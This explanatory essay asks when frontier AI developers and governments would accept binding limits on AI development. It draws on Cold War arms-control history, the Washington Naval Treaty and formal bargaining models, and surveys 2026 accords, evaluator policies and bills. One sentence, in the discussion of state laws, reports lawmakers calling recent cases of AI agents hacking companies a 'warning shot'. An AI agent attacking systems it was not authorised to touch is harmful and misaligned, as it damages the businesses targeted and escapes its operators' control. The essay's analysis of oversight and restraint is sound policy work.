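# When Frontier AI Developers Would Accept Binding Limits: Evidence from the Timing of Arms Control

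## What is a binding limit on frontier AI, and who would have to accept it?

A limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the time, is binding if a party cannot drop it without breaking a law, a treaty or an enforceable contract. The parties are frontier AI developers (the companies or state projects that train these models) and the governments with authority over them. In the United States, the leading developers in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI.

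*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of all four companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. No binding limit on that pace followed. In early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Only one, the SAFE AI Act, would let a regulator cap how fast capabilities grow, and it was still a discussion draft.

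Rival states were in a similar position for much of the twentieth century. Leaders on both sides said they wanted fewer weapons, but years passed before either signed anything. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which shaped the field, uses "arms control" for every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. On this definition the parties can remain enemies, and unwritten restraint counts. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* defines the term more narrowly, as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons.

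Cooperation of this kind does not require shared aims. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three purposes for which governments have pursued arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government seeking advantage signs because the terms restrict its rival more than itself, and it may be negotiating with one that wants stability. AI companies are commercial competitors rather than potential enemies, so the definition fits the United States and China better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic. Like the states, though, each company fears being the only one to hold back.

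### How firmly a commitment binds

Commitments range from public statements to international law. Public statements are the weakest, because a developer can withdraw them with almost no consequence. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", he took on no enforceable duty.

A company policy is a rule that a company sets for itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic could end the policy whenever it chose,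 though outsiders would probably notice.

In a voluntary accord, several parties make the same promise together. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on controls and auditing (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). These deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot but attach no penalty to it.

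A contract makes a developer's commitment binding. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, for example, kept Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until the two companies rewrote the deal in October 2025. The agreement restricted a developer's capabilities, but only for as long as both companies wanted it to, and the public had no say in removing the restriction.

A statute binds a company whether or not the company still agrees with it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state can seek fines for violations. The act does not limit how fast developers may improve their models. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state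 laws on frontier AI described recent cases of AI agents hacking companies as a "warning shot".

A treaty binds states, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up their intermediate-range missiles. Like the other main US–Soviet treaties, that agreement let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The United States left it this way in 2019, as it had left a treaty on missile defences in 2002. A binding limit therefore guarantees only a delay and a public withdrawal, which give the other side time to react.

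Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal form seems to have little effect on whether arms control succeeds, and that success depends mostly on the fear of retaliation in kind. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a legal ban. The informal Missile Technology Control Regime has restrained missile exports, and the two superpowers held back on deploying anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. They also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

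However, much of this evidence concerns conduct in wartime. When the superpowers capped how many missiles they could build in peacetime, they wrote the caps into formal agreements, and Lamberth and Scharre themselves credit such texts with making clear what each side expects. A limit on the pace of AI would need the same clarity, because nobody can retaliate against a breach without knowing what counts as one.

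### Who sets the limit, and what it restricts

A developer accepts a limit if it could lawfully have refused, whereas a government imposes the limit if the developer had no lawful way to refuse. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that US officials imposed limits twice in the summer of 2026, when fears of cyberattacks led them to improvise regulation of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The administration had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

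The distinction between accepting a limit and having it imposed is less clear when a company asks for a law. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, which amounts to accepting a limit on condition that rivals face it too. States have sometimes had limits forced on them, usually after losing a war. Maurer lists Rome's disarmament of Carthage and the Treaty of Versailles's restrictions on Germany. A treaty between undefeated rivals needs their consent, and each government must then impose the terms at home, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do when they pass laws that bind their own chemical firms.

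Limits also differ in what they restrict. Limits on use forbid certain purposes without restricting the technology itself. For example, states banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness but did not cap the power of any laser. Lamberth and Scharre think states could prohibit some military applications of AI in the same way, but that a ban on all military AI would be unworkable.

One kind of limit requires testing before a model is released to the public. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight to test models before release, and Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three bills before Congress, would require government approval for each release of an advanced model. Such a rule does not by itself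 slow research, because a company could use an unapproved model internally to develop the next one. The SAFE AI Act would therefore extend testing to models that a company deploys only internally.

The September statements were about limits on the rate of progress. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing improvement in AI capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. Amodei lists it separately from "speed limits" that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require limits on either growth in capabilities or the inputs to development. Limits on inputs may be more practical, because inspectors can count chips but have no agreed unit for capability.

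A more ambitious proposal would limit risk directly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, for instance less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group calls this its best guess at the ideal regime but concedes that it needs more preparation and may be hard to run competently. The difficulty is that assessors would have to agree on the probability of an event that has never happened.

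A limit on an activity can fail to reduce it. The 1963 test ban drove nuclear testing underground, where the superpowers carried out more tests than they had before the ban.

A limit on total capability sets a ceiling that no model may pass. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a law that would make the most advanced AI illegal, while Amodei regards stopping development as both infeasible and undesirable. A speed limit that every developer obeys keeps the leader ahead, but a ceiling lets the others catch up because the leader has to stop first.

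### Why companies and states can block each other

Companies compete inside one country for customers, staff and capital, and states compete with each other for military and economic power. Axios likened the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both cooperate. If Anthropic slows down, OpenAI can gain customers by pressing on, and if Anthropic doesn't, OpenAI loses customers by slowing down. Anthropic faces the same choice, so both press on, even if each would rather that everyone slowed.

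An enforceable agreement would solve this, but US antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The government can therefore block such coordination by doing nothing, and its reasons concern foreign competition. The Trump administration has argued that international governance of AI would put the United States at a disadvantage to China, as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, makes the same objection to a domestic slowdown, arguing that it would let adversaries catch up.

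Amodei concedes part of this. He reasons that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. How much restraint a US company can exercise therefore depends partly on decisions in Beijing.

Companies can also block limits agreed between states. The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they limited in 1972. But private firms develop most AI, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, so a government that promised another state to slow down would be making a promise on behalf of businesses whose work it may not understand. Trump cited the difficulty of understanding the models as a reason to let the companies police themselves, saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. Firms can also release open models, which anyone can download and no government can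 withdraw. In July 2026 Nvidia rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting such models.

### Terms and treaties from the history of arms control

The *leader* is the side ahead in the capability that would be limited, and the *laggard* is the side behind. After its first atomic test in July 1945, the United States was the leader in nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was the laggard. The *capability gap* is the distance between them. In atomic bombs it was about four years, since the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949. For AI, analysts usually estimate the gap in months.

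*Parity* is rough equality between rivals on the measure that a limit would count. Around 1970 the superpowers had similar numbers of long-range missiles, but the United States still had far more warheads, so whether they were at parity depended on which was counted. The *parity threshold* is the gap above which the leader refuses equal limits.

*Lock-in of advantage* means signing a limit that fixes the present ranking before a weaker rival can catch up. The United States and Britain did so in 1922, when they held Japan to six tons of battleships for every ten that each of them was allowed. A *bargaining chip* is a weapons programme that a state starts or continues in order to trade it away. The United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983 while offering to negotiate over them, and gave them up under a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union.

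A *breakout* is a secret or sudden advance beyond an agreed limit. The *response window* is the time the other side has to respond before the advance becomes decisive. In September 1961 the Soviet Union ended an informal pause in nuclear testing with a series of tests it had prepared in secret. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

*Monitoring* is the inspection, satellite imagery or reporting that parties use to check that others comply. In the 1970s each superpower used satellites to count the other's missile silos. Lamberth and Scharre quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's point that the same openness that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses for the other side to exploit. An evaluator inside an AI company would likewise see its training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

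The agreements that supply most of the evidence on when rivals sign are these:

- 1922, Washington Naval Treaty: capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and restricted fortified bases in the Pacific.
- 1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty: banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
- 1968, Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: barred members from acquiring nuclear weapons unless they had tested one before 1967.
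- 1972, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement: held the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, and froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years.
- 1987, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty: eliminated US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.
- 1991, START I: cut each superpower to 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, on no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers.

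## Why would the side that is ahead, or the side behind, ever sign?

Under a binding limit, the leader gives up some of the gains its lead could have brought, and the side behind may never catch up. Each will sign only if it expects to do better under the agreement than without it, and the two can expect quite different benefits from the same terms.

### One text, different purposes

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer traces the goals of disarmament, stability and advantage to different beliefs about what causes war. People who blame arms makers and the militarism they encourage want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, so they would limit those weapons and leave defensive ones alone. People who think some governments are more warlike than others want advantage, because they believe peace depends on the less warlike side staying stronger.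 A side that is ahead and considers itself peaceful can therefore pursue advantage in good conscience.

It is harder to explain why a laggard would sign a treaty that the leader wants for its own advantage. Maurer suggests that the leader might trick the laggard, or that the laggard's government might be weak at home and need the credit for a treaty. Some observers explain Mikhail Gorbachev's large concessions in the 1980s this way. But both sides can also gain from a treaty in different ways. In 1922, Japan accepted a smaller battleship quota in return for a US promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan in a much stronger position close to home. Each side may also expect the same terms to favour it in the long run.

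The US government was divided in this way over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, thought missile defences would upset the nuclear balance and wanted to stop them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce a far better system than anything the Soviet Union could build. But Laird and Packard came to support a low limit in late 1969, because Congress seemed unwilling to fund more than two of the twelve sites they wanted, while the Soviet Union faced no similar constraint.

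Laird and Packard saw the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet deployments while American research continued. It allowed research on new kinds of missile defence but not testing, and officials who shared their view had insisted on its withdrawal clause. The treaty gave Smith and Rogers an immediate limit while leaving Laird and Packard the option of withdrawing later. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, shared some of both pairs' aims. He told Nixon in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

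Equal numbers can also favour one side. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence magazine, argues that US negotiators used numerical limits to stop the Soviet Union from answering better American weapons with more weapons of its own. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a US think tank, suspects China of seeking an advantage more crudely, arguing that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. Such suspicion can block a deal even if the other side wants stability.

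Maurer has much better evidence for American motives than for Soviet ones, on which the records are thin. His scheme is hard to prove wrong, since almost any signatory must have wanted at least one of the three things. But historians can use archives to test its claim that governments judge a proposal partly by how it would change their position relative to the rival. US leaders did so in private even when they talked about stability in public.

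### A worked example

The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two rivals race for a prize worth 1. The leader wins with probability *p*. Racing costs each side *c* and carries a probability *r* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If they sign an agreement instead, neither pays *c*, the risk of disaster falls to *r′*, and the leader gets a share *s* of the prize. The leader does at least as well by signing if

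*s*(1 − *r′*) ≥ *p*(1 − *r*) − *c*

and the laggard does at least as well by signing if

(1 − *s*)(1 − *r′*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) − *c*.

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, the agreement cuts that risk to 5%, and racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.59 to the leader. Because the agreement still carries a 5% risk of disaster, the leader needs a share of at least 0.59 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.62. Racing is worth only 0.11 to the laggard, which will accept any deal that gives the leader no more than about 0.88. Any leader's share between about 0.62 and 0.88 leaves both sides better off.

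Racing is worth 0.70 to the two sides combined and the agreement is worth 0.95, so together they could gain 0.25 by agreeing. This gain does not depend on *p*, so a bigger lead changes which deals both sides would accept but not how much they could gain in total.

The size of the lead matters much more if only equal terms are available. During the missile-defence talks the Pentagon at one point asked for four American sites to every Soviet one, but Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would never accept anything except equality. With *s* fixed at 0.5, the agreement is worth 0.475 to the leader, so it signs only if *p* is at most about 0.66. This is the parity threshold for these numbers, and it moves when the other numbers change:

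| Situation | Highest *p* at which the leader accepts an equal split |
|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 0.66 |
| Racing carries a 40% risk of disaster | 0.88 |
| Racing costs each side 0.15 | 0.78 |
| The agreement leaves the risk of disaster at 20% | 0.56 |
| Monitoring costs each side 0.1 | 0.53 |

Doubling the danger has the largest effect. A leader that is almost certain to win will accept equal terms if it thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody survives. When the race is fairly close, an agreement is worth signing even if it does nothing for safety, because it saves the resources that racing would use.

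Monitoring moves the threshold in the opposite direction. Part of its cost is that inspectors see secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. *Dual Use Deception* adds that the tension between detecting cheating and disclosing secrets varies with the extent to which a technology has both civilian and military uses. Monitoring that costs each side 0.1 also narrows the range of unequal deals to shares between about 0.73 and 0.78.

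The same calculation can therefore lead a leader to lock in its advantage or to wait for parity. If the laggard will sign an unequal agreement, a leader with an 80% chance of winning can sign now and keep more than three-fifths of the prize. If the laggard won't, the leader holds out until its chance falls to about 66%, or until the race looks more dangerous or more expensive. A laggard with less than about a 6% chance of winning would expect a net loss from racing. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a model of AI races, similarly finds that a leader can persuade a laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind and small, near-term advances are worth little.

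The illustration assumes that both sides agree on the odds and the danger, that a disaster hits both equally, and that *r* stays the same however hard they race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the last assumption and lets states trade a technology's safety for performance in the race. This is probably more realistic, and it makes the danger depend on how the rivals behave.

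It would be hard for the model to explain a leader with a large and secure lead accepting equal limits when nobody thought the race had become riskier or costlier, or a leader turning down clearly favourable terms. But historians cannot observe *p* and *r*, and they can nearly always find values that make a signature look rational. A fair test needs estimates that officials wrote down before they signed.

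### Why a deal can fail when both sides would gain

The calculation above treats the lead as fixed, but laggards often expect to catch up. Suppose both sides expect the leader's chance of winning to fall from 80% to 45% over the next few years. Today they would both accept any share for the leader between 0.62 and 0.88. Once the leader's chance has fallen, the laggard will accept no more than about 0.59, which is less than the leader would accept today, so no single share is acceptable to the leader now and to the laggard later.

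The laggard could promise the leader 0.7 today, but both sides know that the laggard would want to reopen the deal once it was stronger, so the leader may prefer to race while it is still ahead. With the numbers used here, this problem arises whenever the leader's chance of winning will fall by more than about 31 percentage points.

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used this reasoning to explain why a state might start a war that both sides would rather avoid. In the model a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war increases from *p*₁ now to *p*₂ in the next period and then stays there. The declining state will fight at once if

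*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*(1 − *δ*)²

where *C* is what the war would cost it and *δ* is the value that both states put on the next period relative to this one. If *δ* is 0.9, the rising state's chance goes from 0.3 to 0.5, and the war would cost the declining state as much as one whole period's worth of everything in dispute, then the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.01. The declining state attacks. On Fearon's account it does so because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than a future attack. Neither state has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

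The same problem arises outside war. Powell's model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) covers any situation in which parties divide a stream of benefits, cannot commit to future divisions, and can each use power, at some cost, to secure a share now. Bargaining fails when the balance of power shifts in one period by more than the parties' total gain from agreeing. For patient states, if war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, bargaining fails when the chance of winning shifts by more than 25 percentage points.

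Powell's description fits war better than racing, because a leader that keeps racing secures nothing until it wins. The worked example still follows Powell's rule, since its limit of 31 points is the 0.25 gain divided by the 80% chance that the race avoids disaster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to AI and concludes that the commitment problem adds to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

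Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the mechanism in a laboratory. In a two-stage bargaining game, the rising side made offers and the declining side accepted or fought. The odds moved towards the rising side between the stages, and declining players fought less often when this shift was smaller. Unlike these players, who knew exactly how far the odds would move, governments have to guess.

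If the coming shift in power is the problem, the rising side could offer to give up some of its future strength. Fearon noted that it might gain by doing this, since it would avoid an attack. Chadefaux (2011) modeled the idea over two periods in *Bargaining over power*. If the states can divide only territory and care about both periods equally, they go to war when the rising side's chance of winning will more than double. If they can also bargain over the military resources that decide who would win, they never fight, however large the shift would have been.

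Arms limits are bargains over such resources. Chadefaux's examples include the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, which concerned missiles that were not yet ready for use. They also include France's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops ten kilometres back from the German border, though that was not enough by itself to stop Germany from declaring war on France four days later.

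Chadefaux also finds that such bargains may break down when a third state is gaining strength outside the deal, when domestic politics stop a government from giving up weapons, or when one side cares more about the future than the other. In the basic model, military resources bring no benefit except in war. That is roughly true of a missile, but not of a frontier AI model, which earns its developer money. A side that was behind in AI and promised not to catch up would give up income as well as power, so it would presumably want more in return.

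A leader with a shrinking lead therefore has little use for a promise about how to divide the gains. It needs limits on the capabilities that would let the laggard demand a new division, and those limits must be slow to reverse. If rivals had often signed lasting agreements while the balance of power was shifting fast, without restricting whatever was causing the shift, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

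### Holding out for better terms

Even when the balance is steady, both sides may delay, each hoping the other will give way. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) separates choosing an agreement from enforcing it. Enforcement is easier if states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more to lose from retaliation. But the terms will also last longer, which gives each side more reason to hold out for good ones.

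Fearon models bargaining over terms as a war of attrition. Two states want different versions of a deal, and both suffer from having none until one concedes. Each knows how much the delay hurts it but not how much it hurts the other, so a state can hold out to show that it can bear the delay. In one version of the model, the average wait is a little over 1 divided by the yearly rate at which leaders discount the future, or about 11 years at 10% and about five at 20%.

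That version allows only two possible agreements, and Fearon accepts that offers to split the difference might shorten the wait. With many possible compromises, bargaining theory gives no clear answer. The claim is only that some standoffs will be long, and that long ones are less likely when each day without a deal does a lot of harm compared with the difference between the terms. If rivals that expected a long future together settled faster than rivals in a hurry, that would be evidence against the argument.

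Fearon also warns about drawing lessons from successful treaties. States seldom bargain seriously over an agreement they think nobody could enforce, so a list of negotiations leaves out the cases where enforcement was hopeless. Someone who studied only the negotiations would conclude that the risk of cheating rarely prevents agreement. Fearon proposes following a subject such as nuclear arms over a whole period, including the years without talks.

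The side that is behind can have a reason to wait for a better offer. *Give peace a (second) chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) argues that deals to stop a state from acquiring nuclear weapons usually come early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. The late deal is backed by the threat of immediate attack instead of sanctions, but it also has to be more generous. A state that expects the generous offer will refuse the early one and keep building.

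Bas and Coe found support for these predictions in the record of deals over nuclear programmes. They also conclude that a deal is possible only if the alternative is a damaging conflict. But in the deals they study, the stronger states compensate the state that is behind for stopping and do not have to limit themselves, whereas a treaty between superpowers would limit both sides.

### Races to invent the weapon

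Most of these models are about dividing something that already exists. Vally Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, examines the earlier stage, when states are paying for research to develop a new weapon. Koubi finds that the leader outspends the laggard, and that both spend the most when they are level.

Approaching parity can both help and hinder agreement. As the gap closes, the leader has less to lose from equal terms, and higher spending gives both sides more to save. In the worked example, raising the cost of racing from 0.05 to 0.15 lets a leader with a 78% chance of winning accept an equal split. But states spend heavily near parity because each thinks it could win, and a state that expects to pull ahead next year has a strong reason to put off signing.

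Koubi's other result is that treaties restricting research are possible only early in a race, before any major breakthrough. The worked example suggests why. Before a breakthrough, neither side knows who will make it first, so *p* is close to 0.5 and both gain from equal restrictions. Afterwards, *p* jumps for the side that made the discovery, and that side may no longer want the restrictions.

By the end of the Cold War, research had become a large part of military competition. Research accounted for less than 1% of the major powers' military spending on average before the Second World War and 11 to 13% in later decades, according to Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999). Between 1981 and 1987, the US defence budget grew by 38% in real terms, while military research spending doubled to about $42 billion.

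The 1972 agreements fit Koubi's account fairly well. The superpowers were nearly equal and long past the main breakthroughs in missiles, and they limited launchers and missile-defence sites while leaving most research unrestricted. A rule on the pace of AI progress would limit research itself, and on Koubi's account rivals accept such limits only early or not at all.

One partial counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, which bans the development of biological weapons. Several of the states that signed it had built such weapons decades earlier. The United States had already ended its programme in 1969, so it was not giving up a lead it valued. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded the programme it had promised to end.

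## Did rivals wait until they were roughly equal?

The US-Soviet nuclear rivalry is the best test of the parity explanation, because the capability gap closed over about 25 years while US officials kept written estimates of it. If rivals wait for parity, the two governments should have agreed on serious limits only once the gap had narrowed.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the US government's wartime scientific research, estimated in September 1944 that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most. They thought only an international agreement could provide security against the bigger bombs that an arms race would produce.

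Their thinking shaped the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a US government study of March 1946 that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most to write. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the report proposed a UN authority that would own and run all mining, refining and production of bomb material and inspect civilian nuclear plants. The authority would take control in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with explosives. The text, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, left open how long the United States would keep making bombs and did not require it to stop when the authority began work.

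Bernard Baruch, a financier who advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after a system of control was working and states had agreed on punishments for violators. Australia's foreign minister cabled these conditions home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. Baruch also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishments, which would have removed the Soviet Union's main protection in a body where it was usually outnumbered.

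Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. The US ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported that the Soviet agreement would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing stocks. The Soviet proposals at first included little on inspection.

The two governments disagreed about the order of steps because the United States already had bombs and the Soviet Union only hoped to build them. If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and halted its programme while the United States still had its arsenal. If the Soviet plan had collapsed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way of knowing whether Moscow was building any. Two states with similar arsenals can cut them in step and stop if the other cheats, but neither government could do this in 1946.

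Documents from Stalin's files suggest that Moscow treated the talks mainly as a political contest. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained in October 1946 that the delegation's "passive defense" made it look opposed to any verification. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov then publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. In November he persuaded Stalin to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal. But in the UN commission's December vote on its report, ten members supported Baruch's terms and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

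Better terms might not have changed this. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have built a bomb anyway, because Stalin knew that Truman would keep the American ones. That is a late recollection, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time. On this account, Stalin would have discussed limits only after reaching rough equality, whatever the Americans offered.

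### Moscow's delay in the 1960s

By the early 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, but the United States had several times as many missiles. In January 1964, President Johnson proposed that the two sides explore freezing "the numbers and kinds" of bombers and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons between continents. A freeze then would have locked in the American advantage. In July a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress because "the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964).

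The side that was behind might still have wanted a freeze. If the leader is building faster, a freeze at least stops the gap from growing, and a CIA study suggested that Soviet leaders hoped arms control would do this. According to the same study, Soviet military officers might prefer to build more weapons, which the Soviet Union chose to do over the next few years.

Johnson tried again in June 1967, when he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Johnson reminded Kosygin that he had agreed to talks three months earlier and that nothing had happened since. Johnson asked twice when and where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons, more than missile defences, were the source of the problem. He then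 said that while the Vietnam War continued, a discussion of cutting budgets "could not be more than academic".

The State Department's Office of the Historian offers an alternative explanation for the delay. In its summary of the documents from Johnson's presidency, it concludes that Soviet leaders put off an arms agreement by linking it to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. However, the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, while the Vietnam War was at full intensity, and it was negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout. The US ambassador in Moscow thought it pursued the space treaty despite Vietnam because it couldn't afford an arms race in space. Evidently the war did not prevent agreements that Soviet leaders wanted for other reasons.

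In April 1968, the CIA asked why Moscow had "dallied" over the invitation to talk when its ability to retaliate was already more than assured and military spending was hurting its domestic programmes (CIA, 1968). If Soviet leaders had wanted only a secure deterrent, they could have stopped building and started talking. They may also have wanted equal standing. The historian Vladislav Zubok, quoted in *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), thinks Moscow hoped to turn its growing power into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige".

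Kosygin finally agreed to talks in an exchange of letters with Johnson in the last days of June 1968, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. By then the gap in land-based missiles had nearly closed. A US document in the National Security Archive forecast that the Soviet Union would equal the American number within a year and pass the United States in total explosive power in 1968 or 1969. A US intelligence estimate, published by the State Department as *National Intelligence Estimate*, put the Soviet force at about 900 operational launchers, or 85% of the American 1,054, and projected that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States by 1970.

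On 1 July 1968, the day Johnson announced the talks, the ABC correspondent Downs (1968) argued in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* that the Soviet general staff would never have approved them without near equality. Time later reported that arms control advocates in the US administration believed Moscow wanted parity so that it would not have to negotiate from weakness, and cited Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, in support.

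The date also fits the Vietnam explanation fairly well, since American and North Vietnamese negotiators had begun meeting in Paris in May. But the war was far from over, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 agreements while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam. Kosygin probably meant the link to Vietnam seriously, but not as a firm condition. The growth of the Soviet arsenal better explains why the Soviet Union dropped the link when it did.

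### What the 1972 ceilings counted

Johnson postponed the talks because of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened under President Nixon on 17 November 1969, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

During the talks, the Soviet Union increased its land-based long-range missiles from about 1,000 to about 1,500 and quadrupled its submarine launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The United States had added no launchers since 1967. Nixon wrote to Henry Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and that the United States had to make sure the gap didn't widen "on the other side", as Cameron recounts. US intelligence agencies reportedly believed that Moscow was aiming for more than parity, according to Papers Past's *Soviet Nuclear Intentions*, a newspaper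 report from June 1969.

Nixon therefore wanted a halt to Soviet building, but Congress was turning against new weapons because of the Vietnam War. Soviet negotiators mainly wanted limits on American missile defences. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to link the subjects, and a year later Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty together with a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The second document froze both sides roughly where they stood. The ceilings, which Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists, were these:

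| What the Interim Agreement counted | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile tubes on submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Missile tubes on submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

A side could exceed its starting level of submarine tubes only by retiring an older launcher for each new one. The United States could keep 1,710 launchers in total and the Soviet Union 2,358, or 38% more.

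The United States appeared to have accepted inferiority, but the Interim Agreement did not count warheads, and the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each, which could strike separate targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of notes for defending the deal, explains that this programme would raise the number of warheads on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without new silos. Cameron reports that the administration expected to have around 3,200 of the new warheads when the agreement expired in 1977. The agreement also left out long-range bombers, in which the United States had a large lead, and American aircraft that could reach Soviet territory from Europe or from carriers.

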